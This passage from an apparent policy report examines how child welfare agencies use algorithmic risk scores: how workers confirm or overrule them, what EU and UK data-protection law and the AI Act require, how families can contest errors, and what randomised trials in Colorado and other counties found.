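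Several workers told the researchers that they did not base decisions on race, while five screeners said they considered racial bias in the reports and records. One of the five was handling a case about a white 15-year-old who needed nine root canals. His dentist had known for years that he was missing appointments but had not reported it, which the screener attributed to the boy's race. If the screener was right, the boy had fewer earlier referrals on record than he should have had, and a model that counts referrals could not have accounted for the missing ones.

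These interviews can only suggest an explanation for the figures, because they took place in 2021, when the county was using a later version of the tool, and the figures cover decisions from 2016 to 2018. The researchers also used corrected scores, so until December 2017 part of the apparent disagreement was with scores that staff had never seen. A smaller gap is not necessarily fairer, and Cheng and colleagues leave open whether the workers removed justified differences along with unjustified ones.

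### When an override adds an error

In a yes-or-no decision, a worker who overrules a score either corrects an error or creates one. If all errors are equally serious, overrides improve decisions only when the score is wrong in more than half of the cases that workers overrule. Disagreement is therefore not a safeguard in itself, and overruling a usually correct score at random would make decisions worse.

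The Allegheny data allow a rough comparison of the workers' accuracy with that of the hypothetical rule. Cheng and colleagues counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the county removed the child within two years or someone reported the child again within two months. They counted a decision to close as accurate if neither happened. In the original data, the rule was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. In the corrected data, the workers did better, at 50.4% compared with 48.4% for the rule.

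The workers departed from the rule for about 36% of the children in the original data. If the share was similar in the corrected data, 44% of their departures were right according to the first set of figures and 53% according to the second. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about whether the workers or the tool was more accurate. The measure is also poor for judging overrides, because an investigation can itself lead to a removal, and the workers were not trying to predict removals or new reports.

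In the Douglas County transcripts, Eiermann and colleagues found no instance in which workers questioned a score that matched their own view. When a score conflicted with their view, workers usually looked for faults in the model instead of reconsidering. One referral about suspected neglect had a score of 19. A worker argued that the score was inflated because the boy got soap to wash with, "even if it's small pieces", and had eventually made it home from school. The team closed the referral. That may have been correct under the law, but the argument was weak and deserved a challenge whatever the score was.

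High scores changed only two decisions in the transcripts. In one, a score of 16 led a worker to return to unexplained lacerations that the team had been ready to set aside. In the other, a referral alleging sexual abuse scored 20. The team had planned to close it because the child already had another referral open, but a worker then contacted the colleagues handling that one. In both cases, the score prompted a worker to look again at the facts, which provided the reason to act.

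A fault in the score does not show that the worker's own decision was right. A worker who dismisses a score of 19 because it depends on old referrals still has to decide whether the new allegation meets the legal test, just as they would with no score.

### Steps for confirming or overruling a score

The following procedure applies whether or not the worker agrees with the score.

1. Check the values. Compare the inputs that contributed most with the case file, correct any mistakes and recalculate the score.
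2. Name what is missing. List the specific facts that the model did not have, and note whether each one makes danger to the child more or less likely. "The model doesn't know the whole story" is true of every family, so it is not a reason to overrule a particular score.
3. Decide against the legal standard. Ask whether the allegation, if true, would justify an investigation or urgent help, without using the score as part of the answer.
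4. Record the reason in a sentence or two. Use the same form for agreement and disagreement, so that neither takes more work.

Suppose a father reports that his former wife leaves their six-year-old daughter alone at night. The score is 9 out of 10, and the worker suspects that the parents' custody dispute has inflated it. The input sheet lists five earlier referrals. The file shows that the parents made all five against each other, and that two concern the same incident, so the worker corrects the number to four. The recalculated score is still 9.

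The custody dispute makes the earlier referrals weaker evidence of danger, and the model had no information about it. The model also lacked what the girl's teacher tells the worker, which is that the girl has talked about being alone at night. The score also supported investigating, but the worker does so because of the teacher's account. A worker who considered only the dispute would have correctly judged the score too high, then closed the case by mistake.

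The worker's note could read, "The score of 9 comes mostly from the parents' reports about each other. I am investigating because the teacher's account supports the allegation." A supervisor can check both statements.

The procedure has to fit into a short meeting. Douglas County's teams spent an average of 12 minutes on a referral, including less than three on their initial deliberation. A worker can check three or four influential inputs in that time. If a worker doubts an important value and cannot check it before the deadline, they should base the decision on the current allegation and give the score little weight.

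Someone also has to read the reasons workers record. Allegheny's false zeros persisted for a year and a half while staff worked around them case by case. If several workers had written in the same month that the score seemed to miss a family's earlier referrals, someone reading their comments might have found the fault much sooner. Whoever reads the comments should tell the workers what they found, including when the workers were right, because Allegheny's staff lost interest in giving feedback when the replies only defended the score.

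## What the law requires and how families can contest a score

Unlike a social worker, a parent cannot check the file or overrule a score, and may not know that one exists. In Europe, what a family can demand depends mainly on data protection law, which has special rules for decisions that a computer makes alone. No equivalent federal law covers the US agencies.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

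Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such decisions are allowed if a contract requires them, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises them and protects the person's interests. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, explains that the EU Court of Justice treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if a family has not objected.

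A social worker's signature may not be enough to avoid the prohibition on solely automated decisions. Justitsministeriet's *DIU Alm.del* (2023), the Danish Ministry of Justice's answer to a parliamentary question, defines these as decisions made without any form of human intervention. Agencies can no longer safely rely on that definition after the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023).

The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The Court disagreed, noting that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", as Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly"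 on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

According to Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR*, one practical reason for the Court's ruling was that the applicant would otherwise have had nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA could have replied that it had made no decision, and the bank generally would not have known how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

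Applying the ruling to child welfare is an inference, because a Danish municipality would both run the tool and make the decision, and the decision would not concern a contract. The inference is reasonable because Article 22 also covers public authorities, and an investigation can affect a family at least as much as a refused loan.

### Applying the test to an optional score and a default

If workers may ignore the score and often do, the agency does not draw strongly on it, so Article 22 probably does not apply. Article 22 can still apply to a score labelled "optional" if workers never ignore it, because the score then determines the outcome, as SCHUFA's did.

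A default rule is closer to the legal limit. The GDPR doesn't apply to Allegheny County, but the county's figures show how the test might work. Staff investigated only 61% of the referrals that the first version of its tool marked as "mandatory", which is far from "almost all". A default not to investigate could carry more legal risk if supervisors approved nearly every closure without opening the file. The Court did not set a percentage at which influence becomes too strong.

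The rate of agreement can also mislead, because workers may have reached the same view independently. To check, the agency needs a rating that workers recorded before seeing the score. The Danish researchers asked for such a rating in the first pilot but planned to drop it in the second, according to Poul Schmith's *Forvaltningsretlig legalitetskontrol af Beslutningsstøtten* (2021), the project's main legal opinion. Without it, the municipalities would have found it harder to show that the score was only one element in the decision.

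An agency whose score falls under Article 22 would need a law that authorises the score, because the contract exception is irrelevant to child protection and a parent who fears losing a child can hardly refuse consent freely. The Danish project did not want to rely on consent either. Hansen and colleagues quote its documentation: "If we have to ask for consent, then it doesn't make sense."

### What counts as an explanation

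People subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15 of the GDPR. In February 2025, the Court of Justice explained what this phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). The case began after a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check had rated her too great a risk.

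The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation meets this requirement. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

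A recalculated score comes closest to the explanation the Court had in mind, for instance "without the placement in 2024, the score would have been 6 instead of 8". An input sheet that shows each value and its contribution to the score comes much closer than the nine weights of the first Danish model. Those weights would let a statistician check the score, but giving them to a parent would not count as an explanation by this standard.

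Even a good sheet would not fulfil some duties. It shows how the model produced a score but not what the worker did with it, so the family also needs to know whether the score affected the decision and what else the worker considered. The GDPR also entitles people to know why an authority uses their data, who receives the data and how long it keeps them. A municipality could print this information on the back of the sheet, along with the address for complaints.

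If the score only supports a human decision, the right to an explanation of its logic is less certain, because Article 15 links that right to automated decisions. A parent can still ask for a copy of their own data, including the score, subject to exceptions in national law. An agency that explained the score only when Article 22 applied would save little work and would have to argue with every family that asked over whether it applied.

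The sheet can also reveal private information about other people. The later Danish model uses facts about both parents and the child's siblings, so the complete sheet for one child may show a father that his former partner's older son was once in care. The right to a copy of one's data does not override other people's rights. The agency therefore needs a family version that hides such values but shows that they exist, because otherwise a parent will think the incomplete list explains the whole score.

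### Correcting a fact and disputing an accusation

Article 16 of the GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding their own statement. The authority normally has one month to respond, which is too slow for an assessment due within 24 hours. People can ask the authority to restrict its use of a disputed fact while it checks it, but the authority may still use the fact to protect someone else, such as the child.

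This right works well for a placement recorded under the wrong child, but badly for a malicious referral. If a neighbour made a false report out of spite, the record that the municipality received a referral is still true. The parent can add a statement saying that the neighbour lied, but a model that counts referrals will count this one anyway, because the statement is not part of its input.

A parent also cannot easily have the score itself corrected. A score of 9 is a forecast based on a group of children, and nobody can prove it wrong for one child on the day of the meeting. The parent can challenge the inputs, object to the use of the score, or argue that the decision was wrong regardless of the score. The last option will often be the most useful, because the decision is what affects the family.

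### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists the high-risk uses and does not name child protection. The nearest entry covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public assistance benefits and services, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them.

There is a good argument that the Danish tool would fit the entry. Danish law requires municipalities to assess a referral to establish whether the child needs special support, which is close to asking whether the child is eligible for a service. A US-style tool that only helps a hotline decide whether to investigate fits less well. The Act's preamble weakens the case for both tools, because it illustrates the entry with matters such as illness, old age, unemployment and housing. The Danish score also predicts removal, not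 eligibility. An agency would be wise to assume that the entry applies until a court or regulator says otherwise. The Act exempts some listed systems that do only preparatory work, but a risk score would not qualify because it profiles people.

The AI Act's definition covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, and that "may", but need not, adapt after deployment. The Danish project's tool can meet this definition even though it stopped learning after building its decision trees from 120,000 referrals. The Act therefore does not support TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter's 2023 argument that the tool was not AI because it could not update itself.

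For high-risk systems, three articles matter most here:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | The developer | A design that lets people understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output |
| 26 | The agency using the system | Overseers with the competence, training and authority to do the job, monitoring of the system in use, and notice to people about whom it makes or helps to make decisions |
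| 86 | The agency using the system | On request, a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects the person, and of the decision's main elements |

Articles 26 and 86 of the EU AI Act would help families where the GDPR does not, because they also cover systems that only assist a person. An agency could not avoid them by showing that a social worker signed the decision. Under Article 86, a family could also ask how the score had affected the decision, which the input sheet does not show, but the article does not entitle them to a new decision.

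The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk rules. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. On that timetable, Articles 14 and 26 do not yet bind a child welfare agency in December 2026. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it covers only systems that those rules class as high-risk, so it is doubtful whether a family could rely on it any sooner.

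The Act's bans have applied since February 2025. One prohibits "social scoring" that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in a context unrelated to the data. The European Commission's guidelines on the bans give the example of a tool that identifies children "at risk" partly from their parents' social behaviour in several unrelated settings, and that can lead to children being removed over minor failings such as missed medical appointments. A model that uses only a family's child welfare record is very different from that tool, but adding traffic fines or unpaid bills to improve its AUC would make it more similar.

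### The United Kingdom's test

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose data protection rules mostly took effect in February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can add detail through regulations.

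The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, advises that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the outcome, and should weigh the other available information. A supervisor who approves sixty suggested case closures in an hour would not meet this standard, even with formal authority to reject them.

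UK law now allows most solely automated decisions if people receive information about them and can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply if the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. Child welfare files contain a lot of this data, so a local authority could rarely use the looser rule.

In SCHUFA, the Court looked at how strongly the score determined the outcome, while the UK test depends on what the person did. The two tests will usually give the same result, but they could differ on the third arrangement in this table.

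| Arrangement | EU test after SCHUFA | UK test |
|---|---|---|
| Workers record their own assessment, then may look at the score | Almost certainly a human decision | Meaningful involvement |
| Supervisors reverse the default in a third of cases | Probably a human decision | Probably meaningful involvement |
| Supervisors read every file but almost never reverse the default | May count as automated | Probably meaningful involvement |
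| The score settles the outcome | Automated | Automated |

### Why the Danish trial on real cases stopped

The Danish project began with internal legal assessments by its partners and the two pilot municipalities. In February 2020, a year after the pilot ended, two outside lawyers told the team that it should have done further analyses. They were Hanne Marie Motzfeldt, who taught digital administration at the University of Copenhagen, and Catrine Søndergaard Byrne, a partner at the law firm Lebora Legal. TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter reports that Motzfeldt specifically pointed to the lack of an assessment of administrative law, the rules on how public authorities must reach decisions.

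The team commissioned a legal opinion from Poul Schmith, the firm that acts as the Danish state's legal adviser. In its opinion of 11 March 2021, the firm concluded that municipalities needed no special law to use the tool, because their power to handle referrals includes the power to choose their working methods. It also concluded that they did not need parents' consent and that all the inputs, including age, were relevant under the Social Services Act. The firm saw no conflict with the duty to use discretion.

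That last conclusion depended on how municipalities would use the score. Where Danish law leaves a decision to an authority's judgement, the authority may not replace that judgement with a fixed rule. The opinion describes how much leeway the courts allow. In a 1993 case, 724 people had applied for 112 taxi licences, and the municipality rejected everyone who had taken less than 220,000 kroner in fares the previous year. The Supreme Court upheld the rejection of an applicant who had taken 219,790 kroner, partly because the municipality had published the rule and had to make a first cut among so many applicants.

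According to the opinion, an authority should also judge the individual case when a decision is very intrusive, so child welfare leaves less room for such cut-offs. The opinion does allow presumptions if the authority considers each time whether to follow them. A Danish municipality could perhaps adopt a default like Allegheny's, but not a rule that every score of 10 leads to an investigation and every score of 1 to a closed file.

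Under the opinion, a municipality would also have to use the tool in the same way in all comparable cases and give the score uniform weight, unless it had a good reason not to, so that families are treated equally. The project might have struggled to meet this condition, because the second pilot was planned to let social workers use the tool where they found it useful. Two similar families could then have been treated differently because one worker liked the tool and another did not. Requiring every social worker to look at the score and record a reason for the weight they gave it would fit the condition better.

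By 2022, independent legal experts had raised a new concern about *overbelysning*, which means collecting or using more information than a case needs. The tool would use the same set of facts for every referral, without anyone asking whether they were relevant to the particular child. For example, if a caller complains only that a child plays outside without a coat, a worker may be able to close the matter without reading about an older brother's placement.

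Danish law limits how thoroughly an authority may investigate. In one precedent, a taxpayer applied for legal aid to dispute a surcharge of 3,000 kroner. The parliamentary ombudsman criticised the authority for requesting proof of three months' income when it should have seen from the file that the application would fail for another reason.

The firm Poul Schmith replied in *Notat om mulig ”overbelysning” af sager som følge af anvendelse af Beslutningsstøtten* (2022) that the tax case was different because the tool would use only information the municipality already held. It argued that the threshold for consulting existing records should be low, since somebody had been worried enough to make the referral. It also found it hard to see how a worker could dismiss a referral as groundless without knowing, for example, whether there had been others.

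The firm's last point is its best, because a third complaint about a missing coat may mean something that the first did not. Its point about existing records is weaker, because data protection law limits how an authority uses information as well as how it collects it. A municipality could answer much of the objection by letting a worker close plainly trivial referrals before running the tool, but it would lose the chance to notice a pattern.

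Critics had raised the doubt only orally, at conferences and similar events, and the firm said it could not rule out changing its view if someone put the criticism in writing. The firm also concluded that a specific law would give the tool a safer basis. As a precaution, the project team decided not to go ahead until the legal position was clearer. Time was also short because, according to TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter, the team believed it had to test the tool before the new Children's Act took effect, which it then expected on 1 April 2023.

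No court or regulator had found the trial unlawful. The researchers' own lawyers had given a favourable opinion, but others objected, and the trial ended because the researchers had no time to resolve the objection before the law changed.

### What the Danish families were told

The parents and children in the 2018–19 pilot did not know that researchers were running their cases through an algorithm, and nobody offered them a way to opt out. Hansen and colleagues count this among the pilot's ethical failings. The project's own impact assessment later concluded that the families should have been told that municipalities were passing their data on for research. TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter reports that the project then notified everyone concerned and arranged to delete their data by the end of March 2021, about two years after the pilot ended. It still maintained that it had not needed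 consent.

The scores came too late to affect these families' cases, which limits the harm. But a parent who learned of the score two years later could not have pointed out a mistake during the study.

The plan for the second pilot was much more open, because families would see the score and the input sheet. Villumsen and colleagues planned to find out whether workers could explain the score, how families would react, and whether families could challenge both the score and the data behind it. The pilot was cancelled, so none of this was tested.

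A shared screen could help a parent spot an error. But a red 10 may look like a verdict, and a parent who fears losing a child may not want to argue with the person who will write the assessment. The family should be able to take a copy home, show it to a lawyer or relative, and send objections to someone other than their own social worker. The worker should also explain what the score predicts before showing it, because "Your son is in the top tenth for risk" may otherwise sound like an accusation of abuse.

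The meeting may also come late, because the municipality can finish its 24-hour assessment before speaking to the parents. If the score has already influenced that assessment, the family can only ask for a review.

The project's remaining work with families was a more modest plan, described by TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter, to translate and test a questionnaire. The questionnaire measures how far families take part in their own case and how they experience working with the authorities. The researchers hoped that it could later show whether digital tools damage the relationship between families and the authorities. They recognised that, because this relationship is so unequal, even filling in the questionnaire might have consequences for a family, and they planned interviews to find out.

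### What families in Allegheny can see

In April 2019, only the call screener and the screening supervisor in Allegheny County could see a family's score. Investigators and the courts could not, although the county's Department of Human Services was considering whether to change this. The Associated Press reported in April 2022 that families and their lawyers were not allowed to know the scores.

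Hiding the score from investigators and judges protects families from prejudice later in the process, but it may leave a parent's lawyer with no way to show that a faulty score led to the investigation. An agency can address both concerns by giving the score to the family on request, but not to investigators or judges.

The county built a way for staff, but not families, to report scores that look wrong. In the February 2017 survey, nearly three-quarters of call screeners said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said they often did. Some of these scores may have been right, but families would probably find errors that staff had missed.

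A parent who wanted to correct the data would first have to find the mistake, which may be in another organisation's records. The score draws on 21 sources, including the county jail and publicly funded mental health and addiction services. The county's software also sometimes fails to match duplicate records of the same person, which leaves part of that person's history out of the score.

Pennsylvania's rules require the deletion of an unfounded report after one year and 120 days, and of a confirmed report after at least five years and 120 days.

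### What affected parents have told researchers

*Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues, 2019) reports on workshops in the United States with families who had been involved with child welfare services and with people who worked in them. Much of the participants' discomfort with algorithms came from distrust of the existing system, and they wanted more openness and better communication. Several of the researchers had helped to build or study Allegheny's tool, so the workshops were not a neutral audit, although the finding reflected poorly on the agencies.

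For *Imagining New Futures Beyond Predictive Systems in Child Welfare* (2022), Stapleton, Lee and colleagues ran seven workshops with 35 people who had been affected by the child welfare system or worked in it. Participants worried that predictive models would continue or worsen existing problems, and proposed other uses of data as well as solutions that needed little or no technology.

These small groups cannot represent all parents, and no one in them was contesting a real score from an input sheet. Their answers are still relevant to the Danish plan. If a parent's main objection is that the agency has treated the family unfairly for years, a list of accurate values will not resolve it, and the parent may see the list as a record of that unfairness.

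### Contesting one wrong record

Suppose a Danish municipality used the first Danish model together with an input sheet. A school refers an eight-year-old boy who has come without lunch all week and whose mother seemed drowsy at the gate. The person who registers the referral codes it as parental substance abuse. The file contains one earlier referral, from a neighbour four months ago. The model's estimate is 0.189, a score of 9. The social worker finds no acute danger but opens an investigation, partly because of the score.

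At the first meeting, the mother reads the sheet and stops at "New referral concerns parental substance abuse: yes". She explains that her epilepsy medicine makes her drowsy in the mornings. She adds that the neighbour made the earlier referral out of spite after an argument about parking.

The worker should write down both objections and mark the score as disputed, so that a colleague who opens the file does not rely on it. The worker should then compare the sheet with the original referral. The school's letter mentions drowsiness but not alcohol or drugs, so the code was a guess by the person who registered the referral. The worker corrects the code in the case system, so that it does not distort the next score too, and runs the model again.

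| | Original record | After correcting the code | If the neighbour's referral were also removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 0.189 | 0.087 | 0.054 |
| Score | 9 | 4 | 3 |

The neighbour's referral stays in the file, because the municipality did receive it. The mother can add her account, and the worker can give the referral less weight. The worker can also show her on the screen that removing the referral would have lowered the score by only one more point.

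The wrong code may have misled the worker both by raising the score and by labelling the mother as an addict, so the new score does not settle whether the investigation should continue. A colleague who took no part in the original decision should read the school's letter and the mother's explanation and decide again, preferably before looking at either score. The boy still had no lunch for a week, so the colleague might continue with a narrower investigation, or close it and offer the family help on mornings when the mother is unwell.

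The municipality should keep the original sheet and score alongside the corrected ones, with the date and reason for the change. Without the originals, nobody could later establish why it had opened the investigation. It should also tell anyone it sent the wrong code to about the correction, as the GDPR generally requires, and check the records of the boy's siblings for the same error.

The municipality should then write to the mother, stating what it corrected, what it left unchanged and why, and whether the decision stands. If it had refused to correct the code, she could have complained to Datatilsynet, the Danish data protection authority. Datatilsynet can deal with the record but not with whether her son needs protection. She would have to go to Ankestyrelsen to appeal a decision, such as a placement, where Danish law allows it. The letter should give her the addresses of both authorities.

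## Whether access to a score changes decisions and outcomes

The effort of letting workers check a score and families contest it is worthwhile only if the score helps to protect children. The Danish pilot and the New Zealand simulation could not test this, because neither affected a real case. Several US agencies have used scores on real referrals for years, but comparing referrals with and without a score can mislead. Workers may look up the score mainly for families who already worry them, and an agency that introduces a tool often changes its policies at the same time. The best studies therefore randomly select whose scores workers can see.

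### A randomised trial in Colorado

The economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran such a trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. The February 2026 version of their paper, *Better Together?*, covers 4,681 children in 2,832 referrals.

The first time someone reported a household during the trial, software randomly assigned it to one of two groups. Workers could see scores for households in only one group. A household stayed in its group if someone reported it again. Without this rule, households with many referrals would probably have had a visible score eventually, making the two groups less distinct.

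Teams of about five social workers first heard the caller's account read aloud. One of them, usually the supervisor, then opened the tool, which showed a score from 1 to 20 for each child and displayed the highest score in the household most prominently. A chart showed how often the authorities later removed children with each score, from less than 0.5% at a score of 1 to 48% at a score of 20. The score summarised the family's history and took no account of the new allegation. Workers knew what kinds of data the tool used but got no explanation of why a particular score was high or low.

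The county encouraged teams to look at the score but did not require it. Teams wrote the score down in at least 73% of the discussions where it was available. The analysis compares the two groups as the software assigned them, whether or not teams looked at the score, so it measures the effect of having access to a score rather than of using one.

### Fewer injuries, but with a wide margin of error

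Most measures of child welfare decisions come from the agency's own records, which the decisions affect. Grimon and Mills instead used statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after each child's first referral in the trial. They counted six kinds of visit that research has linked to maltreatment. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if access to the score had no effect.

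| Kind of hospital visit | Visits per 100 children without access | Change with access | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admission | 54.3 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury | 16.6 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 13.7 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Substance use or exposure | 7.9 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Doctor-confirmed maltreatment | 1.2 | −16% | 0.585 |

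All six estimates are in the direction of less harm, but none is statistically significant at the 5% level on its own. The 21% fall in injury admissions (29% in an earlier version of the paper) amounts to about three fewer admissions per 100 children. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the standard error, runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%.

The main result is for a harm index that weights the six measures equally. Access lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). For comparison, the index was 0.46 standard deviations higher for children who entered foster care during the trial than for other children. The researchers had registered the six measures in advance, but not the index or any other way of combining them. When they counted distinct hospital visits instead, they found a 13% fall (p = 0.100).

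Much of the benefit may come from a small number of children. The share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell from 1.5% to about 0.6%, or about 20 fewer children. The drop was statistically significant (p = 0.004), but the researchers had not registered this comparison in advance. They estimate that if access prevented the maltreatment of 20 children, it would save at least $1.25 million in public spending, while building the tool and running it for two years cost about $280,000. They acknowledge that the savings would be smaller if many of these children had already been victims, which they consider possible.

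Some checks support the finding. For 11% of the children assigned to the group with scores, workers tried to see the score but a temporary fault prevented it, and these children did no better than those in the group without scores. Hospital visits as a whole did not fall significantly, so families do not seem to have stopped seeking care. The trial found no clear effect on removals or new referrals, but it was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals.

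The researchers have also corrected two earlier findings. One draft reported strong evidence that access to the score had narrowed gaps in harm between groups of children, but a statistical command had produced that result in error. Another draft reported a slight change in how investigation rates varied with the score, but the change disappeared when they excluded 544 children whose referrals had gone to overflow teams that never opened the tool.

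### How a score could help without anyone following it

Access to the score did not change the overall investigation rate, which stayed at about 30%. With or without access, teams were about as likely to investigate children with high scores as children with low ones. If the score helped, it must have led teams to choose different children from among those with similar scores.

Access to the score may have helped teams recognise the safer cases. Among children whose referrals the teams closed, the harm index was later 0.06 standard deviations lower if the team had access, although this difference is significant only at the 10% level. Investigators, who normally did not see the score, found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had access and 6% when it did not.

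Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised the family's history, so the team could concentrate on what was new. A team that sees a score of 17 can infer that the family has a long record and ask what has changed since the last investigation. The discussion notes fit this explanation. When teams had access to the score, their notes were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to include words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". The reduction in harm was also concentrated in difficult referrals, such as those where the notes showed signs of uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

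The notes can't show that these changes in discussion led to better choices. The trial also could not rule out that any number on the screen, whatever its value, would have reminded teams to consider the family's history.

The explanation also holds only if investigations, or the services that followed them, protected some of the riskier children whom teams moved from the closed group to the investigated group. Moving them would not by itself have changed the average harm across both groups, but that average fell. The trial did not randomise investigations, so it did not test this directly.

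### Whether the score would have done better alone

Researchers call a person and an algorithm complementary when they make better decisions together than either would alone. The Colorado trial could not include a group in which the score alone decided which cases to investigate, because state law requires some investigations and forbids others regardless of the score. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened in such a group.

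They took the children whose teams had no access, ranked them by score, and supposed that the agency had investigated the top 30%. Where this rule agreed with the team's actual decision, they used the child's real hospital record. For children whom only the team had investigated, they assumed that the child would have been just as well off without the investigation, an assumption that favours the algorithm. For children whom only the rule would have investigated, they tried a range of assumptions about how much an investigation would help.

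Teams with access did better than this generous version of the algorithm under realistic assumptions, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The evidence that people and the score complemented each other is therefore only suggestive for safety. It is stronger for fairness, because the rule would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than teams without a score did, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm to them.

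The researchers also asked whether the county should have required an investigation for the highest scores, as Allegheny County does by default. Among teams without access to the score, children who scored 20 and whose referrals were closed later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. With access, the figure was only 0.1, so a mandatory rule would have added little. This difference, too, is significant only at the 10% level.

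Without access to the score, teams in the trial investigated Black children with below-median scores about 60 percentage points more often than other children in that range. With access, the gap disappeared. This is the trial's most striking result on race, but it has the weakest basis, because the whole trial included only about 170 Black children and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23. Across all scores, access lowered the investigation rate for Black children by an estimated 13 percentage points, with a wide margin of error.

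### A score that appeared only in the morning

Another large county, in the western United States, introduced a similar score in December 2021. Because of a technical limitation, teams could display it in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used this difference to study the effect of access. Their data contain about 130,000 records from October 2020 to September 2023, each for one child on one referral, but their main estimates use at most 22,804 of them.

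The abstract describes the method as difference-in-differences, but the researchers acknowledge in their limitations section that they could not make such an estimate. It would have compared the gap between morning and afternoon decisions before the launch with the gap afterwards. If, for example, morning teams had investigated 5 percentage points more referrals than afternoon teams before the launch and 2 points more after it, the estimate would have been that access lowered the rate by 3 points. The county's timestamps were unreliable, so the researchers could not tell which pre-launch referrals teams had discussed in the morning.

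The missing labels matter because, after the launch, morning teams investigated 48% of referrals and afternoon teams 37%, although the average score was about the same in both sessions. Without knowing the gap before the launch, nobody can tell whether access to the score raised the morning rate, lowered it or left it unchanged.

Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that access to the score reduced investigations of low-risk referrals, did not affect higher-risk ones, and moved some cases to a less intrusive form of investigation. Their results section is inconsistent about low-risk referrals. They first attribute the overall effect to "increasing screening rates for very low and low risk referrals", then a few lines later describe a decrease for low-risk and medium-risk referrals. The table below combines the coefficients from their most fully adjusted models.

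| Risk band | Change in investigation rate with access to the score, percentage points | Change when the team used the score, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | −3.7 | −1.8 |
| Low | −4.0 | −9.1 |
| Medium | −2.2 | −8.6 |
| High | +4.8 | −4.2 |
| Very high | +1.6 | −1.7 |

The middle column is the better guide to the effect of access, although the paper's conclusion fits the right-hand column better. Teams chose when to use the score, so the right-hand figures may reflect the kinds of referral for which they looked it up. In the middle column, the clearest sign of an effect is in the high-risk band, where the change differs significantly from that in the lowest band. The corresponding estimates for the less intrusive investigations are negative in every band, which contradicts the claim that access moved cases towards them.

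The results on later referrals conflict too. The rate of new referrals within two years is 3 percentage points lower when the tool is used in one table, and 5 points higher in another. Neither comparison is randomized.

Haim and Vaithianathan also report that the effects faded, even though teams consulted the tool more often over time. They suggest that workers had either learned from it or stopped paying attention to it. That is plausible, but none of the paper's tables gives separate estimates for earlier and later periods. The safest conclusion is that access did not greatly change the county's decisions, but the study cannot establish the direction of a small effect.

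The tool coloured scores from green to red and labelled them from "very low" to "very high". The researchers compared referrals just below and just above each boundary, whose underlying estimates were almost the same. Teams investigated more of the referrals just above the boundary between orange and red, and chose the formal type of investigation for more of them. They were no more likely to investigate referrals just above the other boundaries. Teams may therefore treat a red label as a recommendation even if the agency has not attached one to it.

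### Trials in Douglas and Northampton counties

The trial that accompanied Douglas County's tool was meant to last a year, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman, who published their results in 2025, randomised teams rather than families, so a family reported twice could have a visible score the first time and not the second. This and disruption from the pandemic left the trial too small to detect effects on what later happened to children.

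The study did find some effects on decisions. Eiermann and colleagues, a group that includes all three researchers, summarise that teams investigated slightly more high-risk referrals, but the share of low-risk referrals they closed did not fall. High scores also had more influence than low ones in the New Zealand simulation. *Better Together?* adds that an earlier version of the study found a small reduction in discussion time.

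The transcripts of Douglas County's meetings help explain why the effect was small. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores but found those in between less useful, because they had to either investigate a referral or close it. One worker called a score of 12 "a very neutral number for me". Across the 207 referrals, Eiermann and colleagues found no significant relationship between the score and the decision.

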